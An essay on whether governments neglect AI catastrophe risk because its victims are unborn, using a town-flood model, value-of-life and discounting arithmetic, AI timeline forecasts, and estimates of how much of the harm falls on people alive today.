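# Short AI timelines and catastrophe risk borne by people alive today

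## The claim that catastrophe is neglected because its victims are not yet born

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers think it could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The survivors might recover, so a global catastrophe is not necessarily existential. Mitigation is the spending, rules or delay adopted to make either kind of catastrophe less likely. Shulman and Thornley say governments do very little of it.

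A common explanation for the neglect of catastrophic risk is that most of the victims are not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and those generations cannot vote or pay taxes today. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture given at the University of Tasmania, states of extinction that "the people with the biggest stake in avoiding it are mostly not yet born".

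AI timelines weaken this explanation. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or a named milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Many forecasters now expect transformative AI within years or decades. If they are right, a great many of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are already alive, and many of them vote.

### A town and its flood

Take a town of 10,000 people on a river. Its engineers expect a single flood, 150 years from now, that will drown ten residents. A wall would prevent it, but only if the town builds it now, and it costs $2 million, or $200 a head. (Leave the ruined houses out of it, and suppose that the town neither grows nor shrinks.)

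A town council might have to decide whether to build a wall against a flood that no current voter will be there to see. If it doesn't build the wall, present residents keep their $200, and the flood damage falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externality. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* is a factory whose pollution reaches people who never bought anything from it. When the people affected are not yet born, the externality is intergenerational.

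The neighbours of a dirty factory can sue, vote for a clean-air law, or offer the owner money to fit a filter. The town's future residents can do none of this, and they have no market in which to show what the wall is worth to them. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that future people, unlike most other groups, cannot advocate for themselves. So what the town pays will depend only on how much its living residents care about people five or six generations away. They may pay something, but there is no reason to expect it to match what those future people would have paid.

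The wall also protects every house behind it, including those of people who refused to contribute, and protecting one house leaves no less protection for the next. Goods with both properties are called public goods, and people tend to underpay for them even when everyone affected is alive and well informed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a public good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob buys it alone, he loses 50 and Sally gets the full 100 without paying. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both end up with zero.

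A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped pay for it. The Australian Treasury lecture counts the survival of the species as one, since a country that lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for all the others too. A town can prevent free-riding by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to tax every country.

Suppose instead that the flood is due in ten years and everything else is the same. Shulman and Thornley calculate from population projections that 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of other causes within ten years. If the town is typical, about 9,350 of its 10,000 residents will still be alive when the flood comes, and each will have roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of drowning. The wall would now protect nearly the same people who would pay for it, and they can vote out a council that does nothing.

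If AI timelines are short, the risk of catastrophe falls largely on people alive today, which almost removes the intergenerational externality. The public-good problem remains, because each household would still prefer that others pay for prevention. Tax funding is therefore needed as much as it would be if the victims were not yet born.

### What the wall is worth

Whether the town pays too little depends on what ten lives are worth in money. Government economists answer a narrower question, which is how much people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. (Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* also adds up 10,000 small risk reductions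 to get one life.) The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Analysts estimate such figures by asking people or by observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley mention purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms, and the extra wages paid for servicing nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million. At a round $10 million each, preventing ten deaths is worth $100 million, fifty times the price of the wall.

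But those deaths are in the future, and governments value later benefits less than present ones, at a yearly rate called the discount rate. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Britain's 3.5% rate consists of half a percentage point for pure preference for having things sooner, two points for the expectation that people will be richer later, and one point for catastrophic risk. Britain uses lower rates for projects that run beyond 30 years.

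For the town, the choice of rate matters enormously at one date and hardly at all at the other.

| Discount rate | Present worth of preventing ten deaths in 150 years | Present worth of preventing ten deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.1 million | $82 million |
| 3% | $1.2 million | $74 million |
| 7% | $3,900 | $51 million |

The wall against the distant flood costs $2 million, and its benefit exceeds that at a discount rate of 2% but not at 3%. American guidance from 2003 used rates of 3% and 7%, and a 2023 revision lowered the central rate to 2%, as the journal article *Circular A-4* explains. In February 2025 the White House budget office rescinded the revision and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A town that followed federal practice would have reversed its decision about the wall twice in two years without learning anything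 new about the river. The wall against the near flood has a benefit at least 25 times its cost at every rate in the table. The benefit still far exceeds the cost if the town excludes the roughly 6% that goes to people who are not yet born.

An old complaint about discounting is that it makes sense for money but very little sense for lives. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, discounting at 5% a year makes one life today outweigh 8 billion lives five centuries from now, which most people would not accept.

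Discounting gives future people less weight, while person-affecting moral views leave some of them out altogether. On these views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and in the version relevant here those are the people who already exist. Extinction is then terrible because of what it does to the living, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The lecture contrasts this with the total view, on which the happy lives that never happen are also a loss, and states that the intergenerational externality arises only if future lives count.

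(The flood is an imperfect model on this point. The people in danger 150 years from now will exist whether or not the town builds the wall, and then ten of them will drown. Most of the future people whom extinction affects would never exist at all. It is quite possible to think that the drowned have a complaint and the never-born do not.)

Neglecting a risk means spending far less on it than the benefits to the people being counted would justify, so whether a risk is neglected depends on who is counted. A town that counts only its living residents would neglect them by ignoring a flood expected within their lifetimes, but not by ignoring one expected after their deaths.

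### The prediction

The explanation is that societies spend too little on extinction-level dangers mainly because the people with most to lose are absent from today's elections and markets. The lecture also lists other causes, including free-riding between countries and the little political credit leaders get for preventing disasters, and it does not rank the absence of future generations above them. The weaker claim, that the absence of future generations contributes something, is hard to dispute and also hard to test.

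The stronger claim, that catastrophe is neglected mainly because its victims are not yet born, can be tested. If it is true, spending should rise as the danger comes to threaten living voters. The town should start building at some point as the forecast shortens from 150 years to ten. If the forecast shortens and the budget doesn't change, something other than the victims' absence is keeping spending down.

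A few things complicate the test.

Voters can only respond to a danger they have heard of and believe in. If engineers don't publish their forecast of a disaster, the town will spend nothing on preventing it, whether the disaster is near or distant, and we can't infer from this how the town treats the unborn. So we need evidence about public opinion as well as spending.

The size of the increase in spending matters too. A town that went from spending nothing on sandbags to spending $20,000 would show an infinite percentage increase, but it would still be neglecting a flood worth tens of millions of dollars to prevent. Spending should be compared with what people alive today have at stake. Even if they expect a catastrophe within their lifetimes, we shouldn't expect them to fund prevention fully, because prevention is still a public good and no global authority can tax people to pay for it.

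The most serious complication is that moving the flood closer both turns its victims into voters and removes most of the discount on their deaths. A town that was impatient, but not particularly indifferent to the unborn, would also spend more on a flood in ten years than on one in 150. A rise in spending would therefore only weakly support the claim that the town neglected the flood because its victims were not yet born. It would be more informative if spending did not rise, because that would count against both the absence of the victims and the distance of the date as the main obstacle.

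### A small share and a sufficient stake

Arguments about this explanation often confuse two questions. The first is what share of the total harm would fall on people alive today. The second is whether the harm to those people is enough by itself to justify much more spending than there is now.

If the flood in the earlier example, due in ten years, also breached an old chemical store, poison would seep into the wells and kill another 990 people over the following centuries. The living would then make up about 1% of the victims instead of nearly all of them. But the wall would still cost each resident $200, and at $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of drowning would still be worth $10,000 to each of them before discounting. With 99,990 later deaths, the living's share would fall to 0.01%, and the wall would be just as good a purchase for them.

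The reverse is also possible. If there were no chemical store and the wall cost $200 million, nearly all the victims would be living residents, but the wall still wouldn't be worth building for their sake, because it would cost twice the value of ten statistical lives.

The share of the loss borne by people alive today also depends heavily on who is counted. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. That total covers only people living at the time of the disaster. If it also included everyone who might have been born in the centuries after an extinction, the share going to those already alive in 2025 would be tiny. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a catastrophe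 that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. The deaths of the last 1% add little to the loss if only the present generation counts, but they add more than all the other deaths if every generation counts equally.

It may be true both that nearly all the harm of extinction falls on the unborn and that the living have ample reason to pay for prevention. Shulman and Thornley make the second claim about real catastrophes, and they do not need to deny the first. Suppose a town is voting on a $200 tax to build a protective wall. A resident deciding how to vote doesn't need to know what share of the harm would fall on later generations. If her own stake is enough to justify the wall and the town still doesn't build it, later generations' lack of a say cannot explain why. It could explain only why the town doesn't build the even bigger wall that would be worth building if later generations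 counted too.

### Four views of what follows

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how short timelines affect the explanation. Some think it still holds, because people not yet born would bear most of the harm even if the catastrophe came soon. Others think the danger to living people already justifies far more mitigation than governments fund, so the shortfall must have another cause. Others reply that living people also could gain a great deal from AI in health, income and perhaps years of life, and might reasonably accept some danger to get it. And some think the danger is remote or small, in which case low spending may not be neglect.

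## How much of the harm would fall on people alive today

How many of the victims would be people alive today depends on when the catastrophe happens. Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach a specified level of ability, rather than when a catastrophe would happen, and even those predictions differ by decades.

### When the technology might arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point when an AI company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

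Their dates have changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a narrower milestone, the automated coder, meaning he thought it as likely to arrive before then as after. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, gave that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Three months later, he and all his co-authors expected the more demanding milestone in 2027. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

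They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks that Anthropic, a leading AI company, now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI itself. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to reach that conclusion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but outsiders can't check it because the company redacted the most important evidence.

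Other people who follow AI closely are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam is much more doubtful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from usage records that staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for messier work and much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems can reliably finish inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 would have predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they looked at.

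Larger panels give later dates. In April and May, well before METR's report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a demanding definition. To qualify, a commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

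The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. After accounting for the 20% chance that the condition isn't met, the experts' answers amount to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%).

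The panel came closest to forecasting transformative AI when it rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture and another 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. That adds up to about a one-in-three chance of something on the scale of transformative AI within 14 years.

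In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample, asking people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The 1,580 usable responses gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For the same question, the 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098.

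The survey's answers for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart. It is hard to see why, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and the survey team doesn't know the reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 round. The survey is also nearly two years old and probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. It is good evidence that researchers' dates have moved earlier, but poor evidence for 2042 in particular.

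### The catastrophe may come later

A dangerous technology can exist for a long time without causing a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons, as Shulman and Thornley point out, have existed for about one human lifetime, with many close calls but nothing yet that meets their definition of a global catastrophe. If AI follows that pattern, it could transform the economy in 2030 but not cause a global catastrophe until 2110, when almost everyone in danger would be someone born after today.

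Some people in the field expect a much shorter delay, or none. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The magazine calls that timeline an outlier and reports that most people in AI safety think such dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

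Economists usually have to assume a date for the catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, places all of the risk at a single point ten years ahead, and also tries five and twenty years. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over a century, but acknowledge that the greatest danger may be more than a decade away.

The catastrophe could also come before AI reaches some of the milestones. Jones worries about people using AI to invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox, and AI could make that possible without first outperforming humans at unrelated work such as accounting.

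### A world of 80 people

One could calculate precise shares for each date from the United Nations' population projections by age group, but a much simpler model is enough to show the pattern.

Suppose the world in 2026 contains 80 people, one of each age from newborn to 79, and every year one baby is born and the oldest person dies. If a catastrophe that is equally likely to kill people of any age strikes in 2035, nine of the 80 will have been born since 2026 and the other 71 will be people who are alive now. The table repeats this calculation for other dates and counts people who were under 18 in 2026 as children. These figures are arithmetic from the assumptions above, not projections.

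| Year of catastrophe | Adults in 2026 | Children in 2026 | Born after 2026 | Share already alive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 58 | 18 | 4 | 95% |
| 2035 | 53 | 18 | 9 | 89% |
| 2050 | 38 | 18 | 24 | 70% |
| 2075 | 13 | 18 | 49 | 39% |
| 2100 | 0 | 6 | 74 | 8% |

The real world's population is still growing and has more children than this one, so the shares for the nearer dates are slightly too high and the column for children is too low. Some people also live well past 80, so the last row is too low. These corrections are small compared with the differences between the rows.

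In this world, people alive in 2026 would make up most of the dead in any catastrophe up to 2065. They would be 99% of the victims in 2027, 80% in 2042, 70% in 2050 and 51% in 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think AGI is 75% likely to have come by 2065 if it comes this century. Most of the forecasts fall within this period, if the catastrophe comes as soon as the technology does. Only the survey answer of 2098 gives a very different share, about 10%.

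The delay between AGI and a catastrophe matters as much as the date AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2050 and the catastrophe happens 30 years later, people alive today would make up 33% of those killed, compared with 70% if there were no delay.

Some people alive today are too young to vote. Of the 18 children in 2026, four will have reached voting age by 2030 and nine by 2035, and the youngest will reach it in 2044. A ten-year-old who dies in a catastrophe in 2030 will therefore have had no more say over prevention than someone who did not yet exist in 2026. She does have parents who vote and presumably care what happens to her, while people born next century have no one so close. People who are already adults would make up a majority of the dead in a catastrophe at any time up to 2047. So if timelines are short, most of the victims would be people who are old enough to vote now, but their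 share of the dead would be smaller than the share who are alive now.

### Counting years instead of deaths

A catastrophe that kills a newborn and a 79-year-old causes two deaths, but the newborn loses far more life. So another way to measure the harm is to add up the years each victim would otherwise have lived.

Shulman and Thornley used this measure to reach their figure of about 80% for Americans already alive in 2025, if the catastrophe comes in 2035. They calculated it from life expectancy statistics and a projected population pyramid, which gives the number of people at each age.

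The 80-person world gives almost the same answer, and the steps are easier to follow. A newborn has 80 years left, a one-year-old has 79, and so on down to one year for the oldest person, for a total of 3,240 years. Between 2025 and 2035, ten people are born. They make up one-eighth of the population in 2035, but because they are the youngest, they have 755 of the remaining years, or 23%. People alive in 2025 have the other 77%, though they would make up 87.5% of the dead.

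People alive today always bear a smaller share of the life-years lost than of the deaths, because everyone born between now and the catastrophe is younger than they are. In this simple model, their share of life-years is roughly the square of their share of deaths. If the catastrophe comes later, fewer of them are still alive, and those who are have fewer years left.

People alive in 2026 account for about 90% of the life-years at stake in a catastrophe in 2030, 79% in 2035, 49% in 2050 and 15% in 2075. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050. A catastrophe that year would kill mostly people who are alive today, but slightly more than half of the lost life-years would belong to people born after 2026.

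Today's children also bear a larger share of the harm when it is measured in life-years rather than deaths. In a catastrophe in 2035, today's adults would make up about two-thirds of the dead but lose only 44% of the life-years. Today's children would lose 35%, and people born after 2026 would lose the remaining 21%.

Harm can be counted in deaths or in years of healthy life lost, and neither is the one correct measure. Agencies that use the value of a statistical life usually put the same price on each death prevented, while analysts judging a medical treatment often put a price on years of healthy life. By either measure, the harm from a catastrophe within ten years would fall mainly on people alive today.

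### Counting people who would never be born

Both measures leave out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If those lost lives count as harm, people alive today bear a much smaller share of the total.

Jones mostly leaves future generations out of his model, but in one variant he adds a single future generation as large as the present population. He counts each of its members at twice the value of an average living American's remaining life, because the average American is about 40 and has about half a life left, while a newborn has a whole one. Jones thinks this doubling is cautious, since future people may well live longer and be richer than people today.

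Call the combined value of everyone's remaining life today 1. One future generation is then worth 2, so the total is 3 and the living hold a third of it. Jones stops there, but the same arithmetic works for any number of generations. If *n* generations would have followed, each as large as the present one, the total is 1 + 2*n* and

living people's share = 1 / (1 + 2*n*).

With one later generation, people alive today would bear 33% of the harm. With ten, they would bear about 5%, and with fifty, just under 1%. Fifty generations of 80 years would span 4,000 years, which is less than the time since writing was invented.

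The formula assumes the catastrophe happens now. If it happens later, people born in the meantime would bear part of the loss to those living at the time. For a catastrophe in 2050, people alive today would account for 49% of the life-years of everyone living then. If one further generation is included, their share of the whole loss would fall to about 16%.

If the catastrophe comes within about 40 years, most of the deaths would be among people alive today, but most of the total value lost would not be theirs if unborn lives count at anything near full weight. People alive today account for more than half of that loss only when *n* is below one half, so even half of one future generation, fully counted, is enough to match their share.

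The living's share of the harm can stay well above zero even if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever, provided that people far enough in the future count for little enough. On a person-affecting view, the missing generations add nothing, so *n* is zero and the living's share of a catastrophe today is 100%. If instead each future generation gets half the weight of the one before it, starting with half weight for the first, an endless series of them adds up to one full generation, and the living's share is a third. Jones's "effective number" of future people allows this kind of weighting.

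The formula also assumes extinction. A global catastrophe that left survivors to rebuild would prevent many births, but far from all, so living people would bear a much larger share of the loss.

An AI catastrophe might not kill anyone. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey's question about the worst outcomes covers both extinction and a permanent and severe loss of human power. If humans survived but permanently lost control of their future, the harm would not show up in a count of deaths. People alive today would lose whatever that control was worth to them for the rest of their lives, and every later generation would lose it too.

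### Foreigners

All these calculations treat the world as one population with one government. For a voter in any one country, though, most of the people in danger live elsewhere.

Shulman and Thornley use a figure of 330 million Americans in a world of just under 9 billion people, so Americans are about 4% of those at risk. The next table divides the harm of an extinction in 2035 from an American point of view. It applies the age distribution of the 80-person world to every country, which is crude but good enough for a comparison this lopsided. The figures are again arithmetic, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

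| Who bears the harm | Share of deaths | Share of life-years | Share of life-years with one later generation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who are adults in 2026 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Americans who are children in 2026 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| People elsewhere, alive in 2026 | 85% | 76% | 25% |
| People everywhere born from 2026 to 2035 | 11% | 21% | 7% |
| People who would never be born | 0% | 0% | 67% |

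Even if only deaths count, more than 97% of the harm falls on people other than American adults (top row), and most of those people are foreigners alive today. An American government that cared only about its own voters would therefore ignore nearly all of the harm, however soon the catastrophe came.

If the catastrophe came in 2030 instead of 2100, the share of the dead who were already alive in 2026 would rise from 8% to 95%. The share who are American would stay at about 4%, apart from differences in how fast countries' populations grow. No country has as much as a fifth of the world's population, so for every government, most of the deaths would be in other countries.

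Governments sometimes count harm to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley mention that the Biden administration included such harm in its social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the damage done by carbon dioxide emissions. They think there is a case for doing the same with catastrophes. They also suggest that a programme too expensive for the United States alone could be worth its price to a group of countries that shared the cost.

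In the flood example, nearly everyone behind the wall lived in the town that had to pay for it. For an American voter thinking about AI, the situation is more like one wall protecting about 25 towns of equal size, with no council over them all. If the flood were due in ten years instead of 150, she would have a personal reason to want the wall, but her town would still receive only about 1/25 of the benefit.

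## The view that future generations still explain the neglect

Someone can accept that a catastrophe in the 2030s would mostly kill people alive today and still think that governments neglect the danger because future generations have no say. On this view, future generations have the most to lose even if timelines are short.

### How the explanation developed

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, wrote one of the first books on why so little is done about catastrophes. *Catastrophe* (2004) deals with disasters that people find hard to grasp for psychological and cultural reasons. Posner's economic analysis also considered future generations. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions the questions of whether to discount future lives as we discount future income, and whether later generations will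 have greater resources for dealing with the problems we leave them.

Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, later discusses the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, which endangered people who already lived there and could vote, not just future generations. The Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of such a flood at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made future generations much more central in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He starts from the familiar point that safety from extinction is a global public good, then adds that even a world government would provide too little of it. Such a government could tax every country, but it would capture only the benefits to people who already exist. Future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more effort if there were a way to make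 the trade.

By Bostrom's numbers, people alive today could be a tiny share of all present and future lives. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 more lives. The 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that.

He also lists many other barriers, including the difficulty of the science, incompetent institutions and people's failure to feel that a very large number of deaths is worse than a large one. He thinks it plausible that most people alive today would favour mitigation after reasonable deliberation, even if nobody counted future people as stakeholders. If they would, the neglect is partly due to a lack of deliberation, which is in tension with a strong version of his own explanation.

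In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord combined the two coordination problems. Countries wait for each other to pay, and each generation leaves the problem to the next. Ord also blamed political institutions that put urgent business first, and people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example.

### Leigh's five forces

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave the fullest recent statement of the explanation in the Australian Treasury lecture, on 21 May 2026. He begins with a gap between two benefits: what society gains from a little more mitigation, and what the person or country paying for it gains. Five forces widen the gap, in this order:

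1. Future people have no say in today's decisions (the intergenerational externality).
2. Countries can free-ride on one another, because survival is a global public good.
3. Companies and states profit from making a technology more powerful, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh calls this an innovation externality.
4. Nobody knows the probabilities. Insurers can price house fires because a house has about a 1-in-300 chance of one each year, but there is no such record for extinction.
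5. Politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen, and voters gain little by studying a danger they can hardly influence.

Only the first force depends on giving moral weight to future generations, so someone with a person-affecting view could reject it and still accept the other four.

He then applies the framework to AI. Extinction risk depends on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Dangerous capability includes more powerful and autonomous models, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. Defensive capacity includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people want), testing, monitoring and institutions willing to slow development when warning signs appear. Markets produce too little safety because spending on it mostly benefits people other than the spender, while spending on capability mostly benefits the spender.

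That is the third force, and it would work in the same way if no one were ever born again.

### Why short timelines might leave the explanation standing

On the total view, the unborn hold most of the value at stake whether the catastrophe comes in five years or fifty. This holds even without anything like Bostrom's billion-year future. Thorstad (2023) is a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he cites a projection that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. If we count each future person as a whole life and the average living person as half a life, as Jones does, people alive today would still hold only 12% to 17% of the total.

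A society that counted future generations would also have reason to spend more, whatever the date. Suppose that each doubling of the budget lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. Spending *M* then lowers it by *k* ln *M*, where *k* measures how effective the money is. With value *V* at stake, the net gain is *kV* ln *M* − *M*, which is largest when *M* = *kV*, so the best budget is proportional to the value at stake.

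If 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, counting them would multiply the best budget by 6 to 8.5. If 10^16 are, the budget would grow about 2.5 million times, probably to more than the world could pay. So even people who agree that the unborn matter equally can disagree enormously about how much of the shortfall comes from leaving them out.

Another reason to think self-interested voters would do too little is that they would pay as much to delay a catastrophe by 115 years as to prevent it permanently. Delaying it from 2035 to 2150 would spare almost everyone alive today, but the catastrophe would still harm the people living in 2150.

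Thorstad treats this as a problem of coordination between generations. To get the vast benefits that longtermists describe, humanity has to keep the risk very low for a very long time, but each generation bears only a tiny fraction of the loss if humanity fails. People are impatient and only somewhat altruistic, and no generation can punish a later one for being reckless. If the target is a one-in-a-million risk per century and our generation runs a one-in-ten risk, Thorstad calculates that at least a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it.

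Short timelines help with only part of this. They give people alive today a selfish reason to reduce the risk in their own lifetimes, though probably not to as low as one in a million. They also don't bind anyone who comes afterwards.

The same problem also makes the unborn's stake smaller than it first appears. If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first, a 64% chance of surviving the second, and so on, which adds up to four expected centuries. With Bostrom's billion people per century, the expected number of future lives is then 4 billion rather than 10^16. The 8 billion people alive today, with about half their lives left, have just as much at stake. With ten billion people per century, the expected number is 40 billion, and people alive today hold about 9% of the total stake. The claim that nearly all the value lies in the far future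 therefore depends on later generations being much more careful or much luckier than ours.

### Would the living put AI first?

Even if people alive today have a good reason to reduce AI risk, they may have better uses for their money. Beckstead argues in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that how extinction risk compares with other causes depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that some disagreements in this area make little difference to the case for prioritizing existential risk. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* essentially agrees with Ord's conclusion but finds part of his argument shaky.

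Donors who want to do the most good per dollar have tried to settle the question with rough arithmetic. Suppose that $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth of its present level, and that this level is 10%, which is Ord's estimate for the coming century. The $3 billion then removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk. With 8 billion people in danger, that saves 8 million lives on average, at $375 each. Similar calculations, all from the early 2020s and all ignoring future generations, give these results:

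| Use of the money | Rough cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare, converted into human lives | $450 |
| Preventing the worst pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Malaria nets and similar health programmes | $4,500 |

AI ranks first, but its lead is too small for the order to be reliable. The malaria figure rests on years of evidence, while the others are closer to informed guesses. The pandemic figure is the least reliable. It starts from a cost estimate of about $104,000 per life and reaches $1,000 by assuming that the best projects are a hundred times cheaper. The animal figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's, and people's answers to that differ by far more than the figures in the table do.

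The AI figure is probably too low as well. The first billion dollars buys the easiest improvements, and later money might achieve only a tenth or a hundredth as much. That would raise the cost to somewhere between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and at the upper end malaria nets are clearly the better purchase. The calculation also treats all 8 billion people as though they would still be alive, with just as many years ahead of them, whenever the catastrophe came during the century. (If timelines are short, this last error is small.)

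Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore reasonably give to malaria charities instead. If future generations are worth ten or a hundred times as much as the present one, AI risk again becomes a much better cause than malaria. So the argument seems right about donors, because a person who insists that AI risk is the single best cause may well need to care about future generations.

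It is much less persuasive about governments, which don't fund only the cheapest way to save a life and routinely value preventing a death at around $10 million. Even at the worst figure above, $37,500 per life, the United States could pay the whole bill, count only American lives (about 4% of those saved), and still spend under $1 million per American life saved. AI risk could therefore rank tenth among good causes and still get far less funding than living people's interests would justify.

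The ranking also doesn't seem to be the actual reason for low spending. A government that passed over AI safety because malaria nets save lives more cheaply would have to keep buying nets until they were no longer such a bargain, but nets still save a life for $4,500.

### Two walls

The town's flood can show what the explanation gets right. Suppose the flood is due in ten years and the old chemical store stands outside the $2 million wall. A second wall, around the store, would cost $148 million. The first wall would save ten residents from drowning, while the second would save none of them but would prevent 990 deaths from poisoned wells over the following centuries. So far the town has spent $20,000 on sandbags.

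If the town counts everyone equally and does not discount, it should build both walls for $150 million. Its spending is $149.98 million short, and the missing second wall accounts for nearly 99% of that. The absence of future generations explains very well why that wall is missing, but not why the town hasn't spent the other $1.98 million, because the first wall is worth building for the residents' own sake.

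Disregard for future generations could therefore explain almost all of the gap between what society spends and what an impartial society would spend, without explaining why voters fail to protect themselves.

Leigh cites Jones's finding that spending 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if future generations count for nothing, and he concludes that standard methods already support large spending on that basis. If he is right, the first of his five forces cannot explain why actual spending is below that level, so the explanation must lie in the other four.

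The present residents already have enough votes to build the first wall, so an explanation of why they don't use those votes has to be about them. One could reply that the unborn would still have made the difference, because future residents would outnumber everyone else if they could vote, and the town would build both walls immediately. That is true, but it would be equally true of any other large group with an interest in the wall.

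A better reply is that governments take time to adjust. In 2013, Bostrom thought most of the really big risks were still many years away, and many forecasters have moved to much earlier dates only recently. Governments may have formed their habits and budgets when most of the likely victims of an AI catastrophe were unborn. The old explanation could then have been correct for most of its history, with today's low spending left over from that period. If so, spending should rise quickly as officials and voters come to believe the new dates, and this defence becomes less plausible the longer spending stays low.

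## The view that the danger to living people already justifies far more spending

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that people who worry about AI make their case needlessly difficult by asking a stranger to care about his descendants in the year 30,000, when they could just tell him that AI might kill him. Alexander cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is roughly right, anyone under about 50 has a personal reason to worry, whatever they think about future generations.

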